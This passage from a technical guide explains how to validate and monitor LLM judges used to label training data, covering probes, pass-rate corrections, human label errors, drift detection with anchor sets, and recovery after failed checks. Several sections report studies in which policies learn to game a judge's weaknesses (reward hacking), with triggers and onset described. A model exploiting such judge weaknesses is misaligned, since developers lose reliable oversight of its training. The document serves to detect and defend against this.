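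Some probes don't need an expert. *BabelJudge* (2026) pads an answer by repeating its sentences, which makes it longer but worse, so a judge that prefers the padded version is rewarding length. The ten empty answers that Zhao and colleagues used as probes also work without an expert, since a punctuation mark can't be a correct solution.

A judge that rejects everything would catch every flawed test item, so each one needs an unaltered version for comparison. *EngTrace* (2025) planted one mistake in each of 120 correct engineering solutions. Half the mistakes were wrong digits and half were misstated rules or formulas. The judge saw the altered and original steps separately, and a mistake counted as caught only if the judge flagged the altered step and not the original.

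When only the style of a text changes, the judge's verdict should often stay the same. In *MAWILE* (2026), the tester states in advance how the verdict on the altered text should relate to the verdict on the original. For example, a paraphrase should get the same score, while an answer with a new factual error should get a lower one.

Probes made by a language model need human checking. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool from the research organisation RAND that rewrites answers and lets a person accept, edit or reject each rewrite. Simple rewrites needed no edits, but when a model altered records of AI agents' work so that they broke a rule, people had to correct 14 of 16. Without those corrections, many of the "known" labels might have been wrong.

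The tool's first results also illustrate the problem of small samples. Claude Opus 4.5 judged 11 of the 16 rule-breaking records correctly, or 69%, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 86%. Even if a judge rejects all of n bad probes, the 95% upper limit on its false-acceptance rate for such probes is roughly 3/n, or 5% for 60 probes and 1% for 300. A policy that writes many thousands of answers could still find a weakness that makes the judge accept 1% of bad answers.

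The main limit of probes is that they test only manipulations someone has thought of. *Stronger Judges Do Not See More* (2026) shows this in a related setting, where a tester assesses the outputs of AI systems that someone may have tampered with. Acceptance of the tampered systems fell when the test included a probe for the changed behaviour, but stayed near 100% otherwise. A more capable judge didn't help. GPT-5-nano accepted 94.1% of the tampered outputs, compared with 88.6% for a set of simple rules.

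The developer should therefore add probes based on the current policy's outputs. They should also report results separately for each kind of probe, because overall accuracy did not predict which judges Lyu and colleagues' policies would exploit.

### Correcting a judged pass rate

Held-out labels can also correct a judge's overall pass rate. Sensitivity is the share of good answers that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of bad answers that it fails. For the cookery judge they are 0.9 and 0.8. The observed pass rate includes the good answers it passes and the bad ones it wrongly passes:

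observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the judge passes 50% of a large batch, the estimate is (0.50 + 0.8 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.8 − 1) = 0.30 / 0.70, or about 43%. Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges and adds a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in both the judged batch and the human labels.

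This correction adjusts an average but leaves the individual labels unchanged. In a batch of 10,000 answers, the judge passes 5,000, of which about 1,140 are bad. The correction gives the developer a good estimate of that number but doesn't identify which answers are bad. If the passed answers go into training, the policy still learns from all the bad ones among them.

Prediction-powered inference is a newer method that doesn't require the two error rates. The developer takes the judge's pass rate on the whole batch and subtracts the difference between the judge's and people's pass rates on the labelled sample. If the judge passes 50% of the batch and 52% of the sample, and people pass 45% of the sample, the estimate for the batch is 50 − (52 − 45) = 43%. A refinement called PPI++ adjusts the weight given to the judge's verdicts, so a poor judge has less influence on the estimate.

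Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare these methods. Their formulas give the following margins for the cookery judge, with 200 human labels from a random sample and a very large number of judge verdicts:

| Method | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 6.9 points |
| Sensitivity and specificity correction | 7.1 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 5.4 points |
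| PPI++ | 4.9 points |

So the older correction is slightly worse than ignoring the judge and using the 200 human labels directly. Lee and colleagues calculate that, if the judge is equally accurate on good and bad answers, the correction helps only when that accuracy is above about 85% and the true pass rate is close enough to one half. None of the seven judges they tested on human preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of answers, was accurate enough.

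The older method's one advantage is that it still works when the share of good answers differs between the labelled sample and the batch, as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both. If 90% of the labelled cookery answers were good, the judge would pass 83% of the sample. Prediction-powered inference would then add 7 points instead of subtracting 7, giving an estimate of 57% for the batch. The older formula would still give 43%.

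However, a judge's error rates often differ between the models it grades. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models' answers to biology questions, with Mistral Large as the judge. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates put it 33 points behind, with a confidence interval entirely below zero. PPI++ with separate human labels for each model correctly put Gemma 3 ahead, but by 14.9 points.

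Much of this comes from the formula's denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is the same J that measured how far errors weaken the training signal. Dividing by J turns an error of one point in the observed rate into 1.4 points when J is 0.70. For Gemma 3's biology answers, J was only about 0.09, so the same error would become 11 points. Fiedler recommends reporting J with its confidence interval and, when J is low, weakening the claim instead of looking for a method that gives a more convenient answer.

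This problem also applies to a policy in training, which is in effect a new model every few hundred steps. Suppose the cookery policy learns a trick that raises the judge's false-acceptance rate from 20% to 40%, while the true pass rate stays at 43%. The observed pass rate rises from 50% to about 61%. If the developer applies the formula with the old error rates, the estimated pass rate is 59%, which looks like a 16-point improvement even though the true rate has not changed. Only fresh human labels on the policy's current answers would reveal the mistake.

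### Mistakes in the human labels

All these calculations treat the human labels as correct. If people mislabel 10% of the answers, even a perfect judge agrees with them only 90% of the time. If people and the judge are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of answers. If they make the same mistakes, they agree on 100%. Human error can therefore make a judge look worse or better than it is. Overestimating the judge is more dangerous, since people and judges both tend to favour an assertive tone.

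Label errors distort the false-acceptance rate most when bad answers are rare. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are bad, and a judge passes 1% of the bad answers and 95% of the good ones. If people wrongly label 5% of the good answers as bad, that adds 45 good answers to the 100 bad ones, and the judge passes about 43 of them. It also passes one answer that really is bad, so its measured false-acceptance rate is 44/145, or about 30%, when its true rate is 1%. Before attributing a high rate to the judge, a developer should have someone recheck the answers it appears to have wrongly accepted.

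Researchers often use agreement between people as a ceiling for the judge. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) asked people whether chat responses broke particular rules, and *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026) asked whether a model had given up its position under pressure. The kappas vary widely:

| Source | People with each other | Judge with people |
|---|---|---|
| *EUDAIMONIA* | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| *Beyond Social Pressure* | 0.40 | 0.41–0.47 |
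| *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations* | 0.72 | 0.48 (GPT-5.4), 0.59 (GPT-5.5) |
| *SkillSelect-Serve* | 0.97 | 0.60–0.62 (on a simpler two-way label) |

In the second row, the judge agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. *Beyond Social Pressure* attributes most of the disagreement to borderline cases, which is plausible, but only 30 items had labels from two people. A better judge would be hard to detect with labels this inconsistent. In the last row, people agreed almost perfectly, so their inconsistency can't explain the judge's lower result. The same is true of Mao and colleagues' school exams. A second expert gave exactly the same score as the first on 82% of a sample of 50 solutions, while no judge matched the first expert on more than 38% of the full set.

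*Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations* divides the judge's kappa by the human kappa and reports that GPT-5.4 reached 67% of human agreement. The two kappas aren't directly comparable, because the judge's measures agreement with the majority of several people and the human one measures agreement between individuals. A majority's labels usually contain fewer mistakes than one person's, so a good judge might agree with them more often than two people agree with each other. The highest kappa a judge could reach is therefore probably above the human 0.72, and GPT-5.4 is probably further below it than the 67% suggests.

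More raters, clearer criteria and a second look at doubtful labels all reduce human error. Many teams recheck only the answers on which people and the judge disagree. That can only raise agreement, because nobody looks again at the answers on which both made the same mistake. A fairer check also covers a random sample of the agreements, and the person rechecking sees neither the judge's verdict nor the first label.

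## When to check a judge, and what to do when it fails

While people label and recheck a test sample, the judge usually keeps working. If it then fails the check, every label since the last passed check is suspect, because the developer doesn't know when the fault began. These are the labels at risk:

labels at risk = labels per day × (days between checks + days to get a result)

If a judge produces 50,000 labels a day and is checked weekly, a failure between checks can affect up to 350,000 labels, assuming the check gives an immediate result. If people need two days to label the sample, it can affect up to 450,000.

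### Four kinds of schedule

| Schedule | Example | Labels at risk |
|---|---|---|
| By calendar | Every seven days, at 50,000 labels a day | Up to 350,000 |
| After a stated event | Before a new judge version labels anything | None for a change the developer knows about, no limit for one that nobody notices |
| At a fixed rate within the stream | One old test item for every 100 labels | About 10,000 for a moderate change in the judge |
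| Before each training run | A reinforcement learning run with 128,000 labels | All 128,000 |

The figure of 10,000 is based on an alarm taking about 100 test items, which was typical for one real version change in Li's experiments. The number could be higher, because some alarms took longer and in some cases no alarm came.

Checking the judge before training works better for a fixed dataset than for a reinforcement learning run. With a fixed dataset, the developer can test a sample of the actual labels the model will learn from, and if the judge fails, only has to relabel the data. In reinforcement learning, those labels don't exist until the run starts.

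### A weekly review at Netflix

Netflix used a calendar schedule for judges that check short explanations of its recommendations, such as a line comparing a holiday romance to one the member has watched. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a five-week trial in which the judges assessed hundreds of thousands of explanations a week.

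Each week, at least three human raters relabelled each of about 300 explanations, and the majority label counted as correct. The sample included explanations that had passed at once, passed after revision or never passed, with extra weight on new titles. The researchers scored the judge and each rater against the majority on three measures: the share of bad explanations rejected, the share of good ones passed, and how often the judge rejected a bad explanation for the same reason as people.

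The judge had to meet this condition on every measure:

judge's score ≥ raters' average − 2 × raters' standard deviation

The limit therefore moves with human disagreement. These are invented scores for the share of bad explanations rejected:

| | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Average | Standard deviation | Lowest passing score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters agree | 92% | 90% | 88% | 90% | 2 points | 86% |
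| One rater differs | 95% | 90% | 70% | 85% | 13.2 points | 58.5% |

Giving the judge more latitude makes sense in a week when the explanations are harder. But one careless rater has the same effect as a week of hard cases, and a standard deviation from three people is very unstable. A developer who trains on the labels should probably add a fixed minimum.

The judge stayed within the band every week, both on new titles and on the whole sample. The trial therefore shows that a weekly review is workable at this scale, but not that the band would detect a bad judge. An alert was supposed to start a revision of the judge's rubric. A person would have to approve the revision, and the old rubric would be kept in reserve. This procedure has never run on the live service.

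The raters also noticed problems that the three measures missed. Some explanations compared stand-up specials that shared the same tags but came from very different cultural contexts. Others met every criterion and still read oddly. This is a good reason to have people read the answers even when the scores look fine.

Netflix used its judges to decide what members saw. In reinforcement learning, each wrong label can also change the policy that generates the next answers, so a week between checks is probably too long.

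### Checks after a change

*Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation*, a guide by a consultant who has helped more than 30 companies set up evaluations, recommends repeating human review at regular intervals and whenever something important changes, such as the model. The guide presents the timing as a matter of judgement. The consultant looks for more examples of errors already found, but always includes some random examples.

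In a training pipeline, the obvious times to check the judge are when its version, the prompt or the source of text changes, and when reward rises suddenly. The developer usually knows about the three changes in advance and can test the judge before it labels anything.

Zhang and Yang propose a test of about 200 calls to the judge on a fixed set of items before a new version goes into use. The developer looks for three problems, starting with the most serious:

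| Problem | Sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The judge no longer separates good from bad | Most scores are the same | Don't use the new version |
| The judge ranks items differently | Ranks change by more than they do between two runs of one version | Score the items again |
| The judge is stricter or more lenient overall | The average moves but the order holds | Adjust the scores |

Zhang and Yang set the thresholds after seeing some of their data, but they also gave the right diagnosis on two later pairs of commercial models. The fixed items can exaggerate a change. The newer Gemma judge was stricter by 0.30 standard deviations on specially chosen proposals but by only 0.11 on a wider pool, where the difference could have been due to chance. So it is worth also running both versions on some recent texts.

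Checking only a judge's accuracy may also miss a known bias. Yang and colleagues found that the effect of answer order shrank across successive MiniMax judges, but swapping the two answers still changed 14.7% of MiniMax-M2.7's verdicts.

Developers can also respond when the judge's measured error rises. In the PromptOps experiment, Kleinkop and colleagues revised the judge's prompt whenever its average error over the last 20 or 50 conversation turns reached a threshold. Seven of the eight settings they tried matched or beat revising the prompt on a fixed timetable. The best setting had a typical error of 0.47, compared with 0.53 for the timetable.

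But that setting's threshold was 0.4, below its typical error, so it probably used most of its 25 chances to revise the prompt over 500 turns. The timetable allowed six revisions. The improvement may have come from revising more often rather than at better moments.

### Anchors within the stream

Li considers a company that uses a judge to monitor a chatbot or other AI system. When the scores fall, the company needs to know whether the system got worse or the judge got stricter.

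Li's solution uses an anchor set, a fixed set of items with human labels that never change. In the main experiments, the set had 200 items. After every five items in the normal stream, the current judge scored one randomly chosen anchor again. With scores on a scale from 0 to 1, each anchor gives a gap:

gap = (judge's score − human score + 1) / 2

A gap of 0.5 means the judge and people agree, and a lower gap means the judge is harsher. Before monitoring starts, the judge scores all the anchors, and the average gap becomes the baseline. A judge that has always been a little harsh therefore triggers no alarm unless its harshness changes.

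#### A test that allows repeated looks

A standard test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm on each run. With 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Developers who monitor a judge continuously need a test that stays valid however many times they check.

Li uses a betting test. Imagine a gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and bets that the judge has become harsher. The gambler chooses the stake before seeing each anchor score, using only the earlier ones. Then:

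new wealth = old wealth × [1 + stake × (baseline − gap)]

A second gambler makes the opposite bet, that the judge has become more lenient. If the judge hasn't changed, the average gap equals the baseline, so the bets are fair and neither gambler's wealth grows on average. A result that Jean Ville published in 1939 implies that a gambler in a fair game has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever turning 1 unit into 20. This limit holds however long the game lasts, so the developer can check the gamblers' wealth after every bet.

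Li allows a 10% chance of any false alarm about the judge and splits it equally among the gamblers, two per criterion. The alarm threshold is therefore 2 × the number of criteria / 0.10, which is 20 for one criterion and 100 for five.

This invented example has four bets that the judge has become harsher, with a baseline of 0.5 and a stake of 2. Li's test adjusts the stake as it runs, but a fixed stake is easier to follow.

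| Anchor | Human score | Judge's score | Gap | Multiply wealth by | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.375 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.500 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 1.50 | 1.88 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.75 | 1.41 |

The gambler's wealth is above its starting value of 1 but still far below 20. If the judge were 0.10 points harsher on every later anchor, wealth would grow by 10% with each one. Starting from 1, it would pass 20 at the 32nd anchor. Real gaps vary, which slows the growth.

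#### Judge or system?

A separate betting test monitors the system. A cheap judge scores every item, the main judge scores about 30% of them, and the test raises an alarm if quality on any topic falls more than 0.05 below its earlier level.

A stricter judge can also set off the system alarm, so Li's rule includes a waiting period, called a guard window. If the anchor alarm comes first, or within the window after the system alarm, the rule attributes the change to the judge. If the window ends without an anchor alarm, the rule attributes the change to the system. For example, if the window is 300 items long and the system alarm comes at item 700, the rule attributes the change to the judge if there is an anchor alarm by item 1,000.

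Li tested the rule on simulated streams of 1,200 real items, with a change at item 300. The change was either the update from Gemini 3.1 Pro to the more lenient 3.5 Flash or the stricter prompt. The delays below are medians.

| Change | Texts | Runs with the verdict "judge" | Delay in items | Delay in anchor scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New version | Chat responses | 60 of 60 | 498 | 100 |
| New version | Summaries | 50 of 60 | 555 | 111 |
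| Stricter prompt | Chat responses | 110 of 120 | 370 | 74 |
| Stricter prompt | Summaries | 120 of 120 | 205 | 41 |

Li's abstract gives the last result as 240 of 240, but the detailed results add up to 120 runs.

The results for the new version are good evidence that the anchors can detect a modest change, but weaker evidence that the rule can distinguish a judge change from a system change. As Li acknowledges, the rule had little chance of wrongly attributing the change to the system, because a more lenient judge raises scores and the system test checks only for falls.

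The stricter prompt was a harder test because it lowered scores and set off false system alarms. With a guard window of 50 items, the rule wrongly blamed the system in 29 of the 120 runs on chat responses. A window of 300 reduced that to 10. The system had also become worse in half of the 120 runs, and Li counts "judge" as the right verdict in those runs too.

For comparison, Li repeated an ordinary z-test on a rolling window of the same anchor scores. Among streams with no change, it raised false alarms in 75% of those made of chat responses and 67% of those made of summaries, while the betting test raised them in 3% of each. An uncorrected z-test is a weak baseline, so a fairer comparison is Page–Hinkley, an older change-detection method that Li first tuned on streams without a change. Its false-alarm rates were 8% and 3%, but it detected the new version in only 8% of the chat streams and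 40% of the summary streams.

#### How many anchors, and at what cost?

Detection depends heavily on the anchor budget. On chat responses, the test detected the new version in 7% of runs with 50 anchors and one anchor scored for every 20 items, 62% with 150 anchors and one for every eight items, and 100% with 200 anchors and one for every five. Li changed the size of the set and the rate together, so their effects can't be separated. The rate probably matters more, because 45 anchor scores came after the change at the lowest rate, compared with 180 at the highest.

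Too few anchors can also lead to the wrong verdict. Li artificially lowered the judge's scores by 0.25 and tested the rule on chat responses with a window of 50 items. The rule wrongly attributed the drop to the system in 48 of 60 runs with the smallest anchor budget, and in none with the largest.

Li's full monitor cost about 64% as much as having the main judge score every item, and the anchors accounted for 20 of those 64 percentage points. A cheaper version cost 21% but missed most of the real declines in the system.

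A developer whose judge already labels everything pays extra only for the anchors. One anchor for every five labels adds 20% to the number of calls, while one for every 100 adds 1%. At 50,000 labels a day, the lower rate would add 500 calls, costing 78 cents at the price Li gives. Using fewer anchors seems to delay an alarm mainly in proportion to the gap between them. On summaries, the stricter prompt set off the alarm after roughly 32 to 40 anchor scores, whether the anchors came every 5, 10 or 20 items.

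The test also tracks only the average gap, so it may miss a judge that becomes harsher on some items and more lenient on others. Gemini's two versions gave chat responses the same helpfulness score only 64% of the time, although the average moved by only 0.06. Li also pools all topics, which makes a change confined to one topic harder to detect. An update that makes the judge accept some rare phrase would not affect its scores on ordinary anchors, so planted probes need a separate test.

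### Pairing anchors with fresh samples

In reinforcement learning, the policy can start to exploit a judge that hasn't changed. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave a judge a known weakness by adding 0.5 to its ordinary score whenever an answer had a certain feature, such as self-praise or particular words. They trained Qwen3-4B on the combined score and tracked the ordinary score separately.

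The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight runs, starting between step 68 and step 478. The combined score kept climbing while the ordinary score levelled off or fell. The judge stayed the same throughout, so a test on fixed anchors would have had no drift to detect in any of the six runs.

People who label fresh answers from the current policy can notice such a change. Sampling mainly from the answers the judge accepted makes sense, since training reinforces those. If a trick appears in 2% of accepted answers, a sample of 60 has about a 30% chance of containing no examples of it. Once the trick reaches 20%, the sample will contain about 12. Exploitation therefore becomes easier to detect as it spreads, but it also does more damage. In five of Wang and colleagues' six runs, the pattern became at least 40% more common in the 100 steps after exploitation began.

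Fresh samples can't replace anchors, because they are small and each one contains different texts. A moderate change in the judge may look like ordinary variation between samples. The two kinds of check together also help to identify the cause:

| Anchors | Fresh samples | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | Agreement holds | No sign of a fault |
| Shifted | Agreement holds | The judge changed in a way that hardly affects current texts, or the sample is too small to show the effect |
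| Steady | Agreement falls | The texts or the human standard changed |
| Shifted | Agreement falls | The judge changed, and the texts may have changed too |

### An example schedule for a reinforcement learning run

The following schedule is an illustration, and nobody has tested it as a whole. Suppose a pass-or-fail judge labels 256 answers at each of 500 steps, or 128,000 in total, and the developer saves a checkpoint (a copy of the policy's parameters) every 25 steps.

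| When | Check | Limit | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the run | People label 500 answers from the starting policy. The judge also assesses 100 planted probes for each known manipulation | Don't start if people reject more than 10% of the answers the judge accepts, or if it accepts more than 2 of 100 probes of any kind | Judgement |
| At every step | The judge scores 5 of 200 anchors again | Stop if either gambler's wealth reaches 20 | Li tested the method, though not in training |
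| Every 50 steps | People label 60 fresh answers that the judge accepted | Stop if they reject 13 or more | Wang and colleagues' runs suggest the spacing, but the sample size is judgement |
| After a warning sign | People label 60 more accepted answers if the average reward rises twice as fast as in any earlier 25 steps, or if the typical answer halves in length | Stop if they reject 13 or more | The signs come from known failures, but the thresholds are judgement |
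| Between runs | The developer tests any new judge version or prompt | Repeat all the checks for starting a run | Zhang and Yang tested part of this |

Both warning signs have appeared in real runs. Rewards rose sharply in Huang and colleagues' run, and answers became shorter in Zhao and colleagues' run. Neither sign is certain to appear, since a reward that climbs gradually looks like ordinary learning.

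The limit of 13 is set high enough to allow for repeated checks. If the true share of bad answers among those accepted is 10%, a sample of 60 contains six on average. It contains 13 or more about 0.6% of the time, so a run of ten checks has roughly a 5% chance of raising a false alarm. With a limit of 10, that chance would be about 50%. The higher limit does make the check less sensitive. If the true share rose to 25%, a single sample would reach 13 about three-quarters of the time.

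With this schedule, up to 12,800 labels are at risk between human checks. More accumulate if training continues while people label the sample, so the developer should pause training or accept that some work may be lost. The anchor scores add 2% to the number of judge calls. If the judge changed about as much as it did in Li's version test, the alarm would go off after around 100 anchor scores, which is 20 steps or 5,120 labels.

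### After a failed check

No published experiment appears to have tested a complete response to a failed check, so most of what follows is judgement.

When a check raises an alarm, the developer should stop labelling and updating the policy, then save the judge's version and prompt, the recent answers and their labels. Even if the alarm turns out to be false, a pause does little harm compared with training on bad labels. Someone should recheck the human labels used in that check before concluding that the judge is at fault.

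A developer who can recognise individual bad answers may not have to stop training. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a family of Xiaomi models, describes regular audits for reward hacking during training. A grader sets the reward of each confirmed case to zero before the algorithm calculates the group's average and the advantages. If one empty answer passes and the other seven in its group fail, this correction makes all eight rewards zero, so the group has no effect on the policy. The share of confirmed cases stayed below 2% throughout training, which is encouraging, but that figure can't include cases the grader missed.

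#### Finding the good labels

The last passed check marks the start of the suspect period. If the developer has stored the answers and labels, they can often shorten this period by testing a sample from the middle, then one from the middle of whichever half contains the start of the fault. Three tests can narrow a seven-day period to about one day, which reduces the suspect labels from 350,000 to about 50,000. This works only if the fault persisted once it began and each sample is large enough to show it.

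If the judge changed, the developer can relabel the stored texts with the last version that passed, provided it is still available. Adjusting the new scores takes less compute, but it usually repairs training labels poorly, because filters and preference pairs depend on individual scores. Zhang and Yang found that a single adjustment could correct the average while removing less than 8% of the differences on individual proposals.

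If the judge stayed the same but the texts exposed a weakness in it, the old version will make the same mistakes. The developer then needs a repaired judge, human labels, or enough other data to discard everything from the suspect period. Discarding only the answers that contain the known trick is riskier, because there may be other tricks. Discarding everything also loses useful data, especially if some topic appeared only during that period.

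#### Returning to an earlier policy

Relabelling or discarding the affected examples is enough if the dataset is fixed and no model has trained on it yet. In reinforcement learning, correcting the old labels doesn't undo the training, so the developer has to go back to a checkpoint from before the policy began to exploit the judge.

The checkpoint from the last passed check is a sensible place to start, but that check might have missed a trick that was still rare. Now that the developer knows what to look for, they can generate 1,000 new answers from that checkpoint and count how many contain the trick. If the trick is clearly more common than in the starting policy's answers, they should try an earlier checkpoint.

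Training should resume only after the judge has changed, since the same policy and judge would probably repeat the failure. A rule against the known trick is unlikely to be enough, because in two of Lyu and colleagues' runs the policy soon found another weakness. The repaired judge should pass all the checks for starting a run, including new probes based on the trick that caused the failure. If no available judge passes, the developer can leave those prompts out of training or pay people to label the answers.
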